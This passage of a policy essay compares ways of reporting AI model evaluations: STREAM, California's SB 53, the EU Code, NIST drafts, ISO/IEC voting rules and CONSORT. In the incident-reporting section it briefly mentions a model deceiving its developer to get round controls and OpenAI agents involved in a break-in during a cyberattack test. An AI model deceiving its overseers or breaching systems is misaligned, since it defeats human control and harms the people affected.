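A vague duty is hard to enforce. If a law told Tamarack AI to test its model "appropriately", the company could defend almost any test, and a prosecutor would need expert witnesses to argue that the test was inadequate. A duty to report the number of questions would be easier to enforce, because the report either includes the number or doesn't. But nobody can penalise omissions under STREAM, so a developer can leave out an awkward result and accept a lower grade.

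SB 53 makes each large developer's own framework enforceable. Suppose Tamarack AI had enough revenue to count as a large developer, and its framework stated that it would release a model only if the whole 95% interval, corrected for related questions, was below 75%. Releasing Tamarack 3 would violate the framework. If the framework said only that the company would "carefully consider statistical evidence", the same release would probably be lawful. The company's lawyers therefore have a good reason to prefer the vaguer wording, although public pressure may favor the specific one.

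The European Code is a useful test of whether guidance can be both detailed and enforceable, because many interested parties commented on it and it has the Act's legal backing. It is often as precise as STREAM about what to disclose and when. For example, it specifies five samples and sets deadlines in business days.

The Code is much less precise about the quality of the tests. Signatories have to conduct evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its glossary gives examples of how a company might demonstrate internal validity, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs and careful reading of transcripts. These are only examples, so Tamarack AI could leave out the confidence interval and argue that it had shown validity in other ways. The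 AI Office could reject that argument, but it would have to explain why.

The Code also relies heavily on the terms "best practice" and "state of the art". It defines best practice as the methods that providers themselves accept as the best at the time, and state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. If every provider neglected the correction for related questions, best practice might not include it, but the state of the art would, because Miller published the method in 2024. The Code requires the state of the art in many places.

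These phrases are vaguer than a number, but they have more force in the Code than in a voluntary guide because a regulator can demand the evidence, test the model itself and reject the developer's interpretation as unreasonable. STREAM avoids such judgements because its graders have no access to the model and no authority over the developer. The Code shows that a legally backed text can contain precise reporting duties, but not that the regulator will use the vaguer ones well.

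Precise definitions can also leave gaps. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly meet the state's definition. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophe that kills or injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls may also count, but not in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of cyberattack skills, and lawyers could dispute whether that exception applies.

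The European Code has a broader category, "a serious cybersecurity breach", which a company must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the Code covered the model in the July test, the break-in would fit this category much more easily. The broad term covers an event that the drafters of a narrow one hadn't foreseen, though it leaves some room for argument about what counts as serious.

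### Whether the law should wait for better methods

Opponents of early legal duties reasonably worry that such duties would fix immature methods in place. Evaluators are still learning how to elicit models' abilities and which tests predict real harm. If a regulator had prescribed the single-answer version of the virology test in early 2025, developers would have had a legal reason to keep using it after SecureBio recommended a harder format. They might also have trained their models and staff for the official test and neglected better ones. Changing a law or a formal standard takes years, during which several generations of models come out.

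A law is much more likely to become outdated if it prescribes a particular test or threshold than if it requires disclosure. A duty to report how many questions a test had, which safeguards were on and how much the model could write would still apply after someone invents a better test. Developers already have this information. A rule that requires these facts and lets developers choose their methods, provided they justify them, would contain very little that could become outdated.

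Legislators can also plan for revision. The experts who led the European drafting recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Code also states that companies may find better methods than the ones it describes. California's arrangement is weaker. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but the recommendations don't change the law or cover what the reports contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

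Flexible rules have drawbacks too. A developer that must follow the state of the art can't be sure in advance what a regulator will accept, and a small company may spend more on lawyers than on tests. This is a reason to keep flexible wording for methods but make reporting duties exact. Waiting for the science to settle before requiring anything would also leave current omissions unpenalized, including those that no scientific dispute explains, such as failing to report the number of questions.

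## Why consensus processes tend to produce general text

NIST's draft on public documentation lets a developer omit the number of questions in a test, but under STREAM, a report that omits it gets no credit on that point. A common explanation for such differences is that many parties have to agree on an official text, and each strikes out what it dislikes. How strong this effect is depends on what counts as agreement.

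### How ISO and IEC reach agreement

The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), a set of procedural rules, define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Its leaders judge whether consensus exists, which doesn't require unanimity. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but opponents have no veto, so if the attempt fails, the leaders can record the objection and continue.

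ISO and IEC used to have separate supplements to the ISO/IEC Directives. In *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, Rossi (2026) told committees that one common edition would apply from 5 October 2026. Under that edition, a standard goes through up to seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides whether to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | the committee explores a subject that may not be ready | the committee, within 24 months |
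| Proposal | members vote on starting the project | two-thirds of participating members that vote, with at least four or five naming experts |
| Preparatory | a working group writes a draft | the group's experts, by consensus |
| Committee | national bodies comment on successive drafts | the chair, who judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | all national bodies vote over 12 weeks | the voting rule below |
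| Approval | all national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | the same rule |
| Publication | the central office corrects errors and publishes | no further vote |

A chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree. A project lapses if it hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year.

To pass the enquiry and approval votes, a text needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, the countries that have committed to working on the committee. No more than a quarter of all votes may be negative, and ISO points out that this total includes votes from countries that took no part in developing the standard. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

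### A committee of seven

Suppose a committee has seven participating members and no other country votes. The members will accept at most 2, 4, 5, 9, 12, 14 and 20 required items, respectively, in a reporting standard. Each votes for any text within its limit and against any text that exceeds it, and the drafters propose the text with the most required items that can pass.

| Rule | Votes needed | Required items in the text |
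|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 7 | 2 |
| ISO/IEC standard | 6 | 4 |
| Two-thirds of participating members only | 5 | 5 |
| Simple majority | 4 | 9 |

If seven members vote, five votes in favor satisfy the two-thirds condition. But the two negative votes are 29% of the total, more than the quarter allowed, so a standard can pass with at most one vote against it. A Technical Specification, which ISO and IEC offer for subjects still under development, has to meet only the two-thirds condition. Authors who work alone can choose any number of items. STREAM, for example, has 28 criteria.

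Countries outside the committee can change the result. If five of them also vote on the four-item text and three vote against it, four of the 12 votes are negative and the text fails, even though six of the seven participating members supported it. Abstentions can help a longer text pass. ISO/IEC encourages national bodies to abstain if they lack expert input or can't reach agreement within their country. If the members with limits of two and four abstained, a nine-item text would pass by four votes to one.

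Some members may reject a text that is too thin, so it is doubtful that members accept any text shorter than their limit. Suppose the member with a limit of 20 votes against anything with fewer than eight items. The four-item text then has two opponents and fails, but a two-item text has only one and passes, so this member's demand for a stronger standard leads to a weaker one. If the member with a limit of 14 also voted this way, no text could pass.

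Another weak assumption is that only the number of items matters. A real member might accept a confidence interval but refuse to disclose anything about training, and two members might trade one item for another. Members may also change their minds, which is the purpose of the committee stage. The members are countries, so a company's objection affects the result only if it persuades a national body.

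The limits also apply only to requirements. A member who accepts no more than two requirements might tolerate 50 recommendations, because recommendations don't affect conformity. A committee whose members set such limits could therefore write a long document with few requirements. NIST's default profile fits this pattern, with 71 entries, of which three apply in every case, but no committee had voted on it.

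### Evidence from other committees

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards by consensus. The task force became slower at producing standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. Simcoe compared its standards with the non-standards documents it published, and linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard.

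Joseph Farrell and Simcoe modelled such conflicts in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012). In their model, each side holds out for its own proposal until waiting is worse for it than giving in. This can favour the better proposal if its supporters are willing to wait longer, but the delay hurts everyone. Choosing a proposal at random straight away would sometimes be better. A neutral party who can break a deadlock can improve on both methods.

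These findings are about delay and don't show that consensus makes a text vague. Committees often write exact standards, such as ISO's paper standard, which sets A4 at 210 by 297 millimetres. Paper and printer manufacturers all gain from having one size, so a vague standard would be useless to them. A committee that can't agree on a paper size or an internet protocol has to keep arguing, but one that can't agree on the contents of a report can write "where appropriate" and finish. The conflicts that Simcoe linked to delay might therefore lead to vagueness in a documentation standard, but his data can't confirm this.

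Research on AI standards has focused more on who takes part in setting them. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon argued that international standards could spread safe practices among AI developers worldwide. He found that existing standards work concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns, and urged AI researchers to join the standards committees. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the proposed law would leave value judgements to private standards bodies in which civil society has little influence.

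Applied to the seven-member committee, both papers are about who holds the seats. If safety researchers stay away, the committee may lack members with high limits, and the text will be short under any voting rule. Neither paper measured how specific the resulting standards were.

### From NIST's outline to its draft

NIST began its zero-draft project in March 2025. According to Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, people involved in AI standards kept telling the agency that they needed some standards as soon as possible and expertise from a much wider range of people. These aims can conflict, since more participants usually means more objections to answer. NIST's solution was to collect comments early and give the standards committee an advanced draft.

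The September 2025 outline was already general. NIST said it kept the templates "at a relatively high level of abstraction" so that they contained only what the literature and stakeholders clearly supported. It left more detailed guidance to future work, possibly a second, accompanying standard. But NIST acknowledged that stakeholders wanted the text to be specific, and it recommended that developers fill in every field.

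The US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, responded in October, praising the flexibility of the model template and asking for less prescriptive language (Richards, 2025). It wanted NIST to drop three details it considered sensitive or ambiguous: the types of algorithm, the model's size and the hyperparameters (settings that control training). It also warned that detailed records of training data could breach licences and contracts and expose companies to lawsuits.

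CADE reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology asked for documentation of whole systems and for advice on what to document first and how often to update the documentation. The group also wanted future drafts to distinguish between the data used for initial training, later fine-tuning and evaluation.

| Subject | Outline, September 2025 | Draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The eight main fields for models | all recommended | one required, one recommended, six optional |
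| Detailed subfields | examples in an appendix, with no formal force | a default profile to which developers can claim conformity |
| Types of algorithm | an example of what to include | optional in the default profile |
| Model size | an example in the appendix | may appear in the model's description |
| Hyperparameters | part of the recommended description of training | optional |
| Confidence intervals | an instruction in the appendix to include them | optional |
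| Stage of training at which the developer used each dataset | no field of its own | recommended if training had several stages |

The three details the Chamber wanted removed are still in the text, but a developer can omit them all and still conform. The Center for Democracy & Technology got a field close to one of its requests, but not the documentation of whole systems it wanted. The order of events doesn't prove that either group caused a change, because NIST also received other comments and had itself asked which fields to require.

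NIST loosened the base template in the draft, but it also gave the subfields in the default profile a formal status that they never had in the appendix. For instance, a developer who claims conformity to that profile must include a version number for the document, which the outline didn't require.

### General before any vote

SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, had not voted on the outline or the July draft, so its voting rule can't have removed anything from either. But NIST may have left things out in anticipation of a vote, since drafters may not propose material if they expect to lose an argument over it two years later. The outline was meant to contain fields "whose inclusion has broad consensus", and Amironesei and Dunietz followed ISO/IEC's drafting conventions to make the text easier to bring into the committee.

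Anticipation of a vote is hard to rule out as a cause of general text, but text can be general without it. NIST published its July 2024 generative AI profile without sending it to an ISO committee for approval, and the profile is also general about how to report tests. Several other causes are possible.

Amironesei and Dunietz attribute the looseness of the base template to its breadth. They were able to make the default profile stricter, even though it covers almost as wide a range of models, because an organisation that it doesn't suit can switch to another profile. Breadth therefore seems to limit strictness mainly when a text offers no alternative.

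Immature science explains some gaps well, such as those on elicitation and whole systems. But counting test questions requires no new science, and the formula for a simple confidence interval is much older than language models. NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies, faced the same immature science but still gave evaluators specific advice. A committee can also choose a Technical Specification when a subject isn't ready for a full standard.

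Companies' secrets and fear of lawsuits clearly matter, since the Chamber raised both, but they don't seem to be the main cause, because the optional fields aren't mostly the sensitive ones. In the default profile, the documentation writer's name and the log of changes to the model are optional, while information about training data is recommended. Amironesei and Dunietz deal with secrecy mostly through exceptions, such as allowing developers to withhold facts about a dataset that they can't reveal.

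Legal risk can also make a text stricter. The default profile for datasets requires documentation to include the licence if outsiders can use the data on set terms, which Amironesei and Dunietz explain helps protect the provider from liability. A company's lawyers may welcome a detailed list of prohibited uses while objecting to a detailed account of a failed test.

Finally, a standard has to last. Developing one can take three years or more, while OpenAI went from o3 to GPT-6 Astra in less than a year and a half. This is a good reason for a standard, like a law, to avoid prescribing particular tests, but it does little to justify making the reporting of basic facts optional.

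### Detailed texts written by consensus

Medicine has a detailed reporting standard that many people agreed on. CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. Its first version appeared in 1996, and the 2025 version has 30 items. To revise it, researchers reviewed the literature, surveyed 317 people in three rounds, and then discussed the proposed changes with 30 invited experts at a two-day online meeting.

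CONSORT requires the kind of facts that NIST's default profile leaves optional. Authors have to explain how they decided on the number of patients and report the size of the treatment's effect with a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. They still choose the treatment, the outcome and the statistical method, which helps explain how one checklist can serve trials of drugs, surgery and psychotherapy.

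CONSORT's organisers did not follow ISO's rules and invited experts as individuals, so no country or drug company had a vote. Most of the experts shared an interest in readable trial reports, because they ran trials, edited journals or combined the results of many trials. Nearly all of them therefore had a high limit on the detail they would accept. CONSORT shows that a consensus process can produce detailed text, but not that a committee of competing companies would have written the same checklist.

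UL 4600, the safety standard for self-driving vehicles, is a closer comparison in one respect, because a voting panel adopted it and it still lists hazards at length. The table sorts some of the texts by how broad their subject is and by who had to agree to them.

| | Narrower subject | Broad subject |
|---|---|---|
| Many parties had to agree | CONSORT and UL 4600: detailed | ISO/IEC 42001: general |
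| One agency or a few authors decided | STREAM and NIST AI 800-2: detailed | NIST AI 300-1 and NIST's generative AI profile: general |

In these cases, texts on narrower subjects are more detailed, however they were produced. The NAAIMES guide also fits this pattern, since the group's ten members kept the subject narrow. The European Code's safety chapter fits it too, because it is meant for only a few companies.

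These texts are a small, non-random sample. The two causes are also hard to separate, because a broad subject usually involves more interest groups. A standard for every kind of AI concerns banks, hospitals and makers of farm machinery as well as frontier developers, and each may have a reasonable objection to a different item. Breadth could produce general text directly, by making some details irrelevant to some users, and indirectly, by adding committee members who will accept little detail. The voting rule then determines how many of those members the committee can overrule.

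### What general text is good for

One advantage of a general text is legitimacy. ISO/IEC designed its procedures to protect principles such as openness, impartiality and consensus, and it notes that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. Governments that regulate products are generally expected to start from a relevant international standard if there is one. A scheme by eight researchers has no such status, however good it is. A company may also reasonably ask why it should follow a rule it had no say in, and researchers, unlike a standards body, can't reply that the company's national body had a vote.

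General text is also easier to adopt. Many stakeholders, especially companies, told NIST that a documentation standard would reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to document a model. A firm with ten employees can fill in a few common headings without hiring a statistician. A buyer comparing 50 models can find the licence in the same place each time, and software can search for it. A precise scheme that only a few companies follow doesn't provide these modest benefits.

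Researchers make trade-offs to be precise. STREAM can be exact partly because it covers such a narrow subject, and a developer who dislikes it can ignore it.

The committee of seven roughly illustrates the trade-off. Suppose its members are now companies with the same limits, and each follows a voluntary text only if the text is within that company's limit. The total information readers receive is then the number of required items multiplied by the number of companies that follow the text.

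| Required items | Companies that follow the text | Items reported in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 |
| 12 | 3 | 36 |
| 14 | 2 | 28 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

A text of nine or 12 items produces the most information. The two-item text that everyone accepts produces the least, and the 20-item text produces less than the four-item text under the ISO/IEC rule. But these totals count all items and companies equally. If the one company that would follow the 20-item text had built the most dangerous model, readers might prefer its full report to six short ones from companies whose models pose little risk. Researchers who care mainly about severe harm can therefore reasonably accept a small number of adopters, as long as those are the companies with the most dangerous models.

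### Whether profiles could combine the two

Profiles let a committee set more than one requirement. In the same example, suppose the base template requires four items and a stricter profile requires 12. The three companies with limits of at least 12 follow the profile and report 36 items between them. The companies with limits of four, five and nine follow the base template and report 12 more. The total is 48, a third more than under any single text.

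Under NIST's draft, researchers or a group of developers could publish a profile for frontier models without a vote in SC 42. Amironesei and Dunietz also invite organisations to try the templates and profiles and report what they learn. The base template would have the legitimacy of wide agreement if SC 42 adopted it, and specialists could revise the profile whenever testing methods changed.

CONSORT has worked in a similar way for years, with separate groups writing extensions for particular kinds of trial. Under the extension for trials that assign whole groups, such as schools or clinics, authors should report how strongly results within a group are correlated. Readers would need this information to correct the interval around Tamarack 3's score. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension, adds 14 items for trials of treatments that involve AI.

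However, CONSORT's extensions build on an already detailed checklist, while NIST's base template requires only enough to identify the model. A developer who finds a frontier profile too demanding could claim conformity to the base template instead and lose only the right to name the profile. If all three willing companies in the example did so, the total would fall from 48 items to 24.

Medical authors have less freedom to choose the easier option because many journals ask for a completed CONSORT checklist, but the effect is limited. In 2012, Lucy Turner and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of trial reports, comparing journals that endorsed CONSORT with those that didn't. Reporting looked more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Better journals may also have been more likely to endorse CONSORT. Many journals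 endorsed the checklist without checking whether authors had followed it.

Frontier developers publish their own reports, so no editor can reject one. A large customer, an insurer or a regulator would instead have to specify the stricter profile and refuse any report that met only the base template. The profile's writers would also have to persuade SC 42 to keep the rule that lets outsiders write profiles, because that rule is in a draft and the committee could change or drop it.
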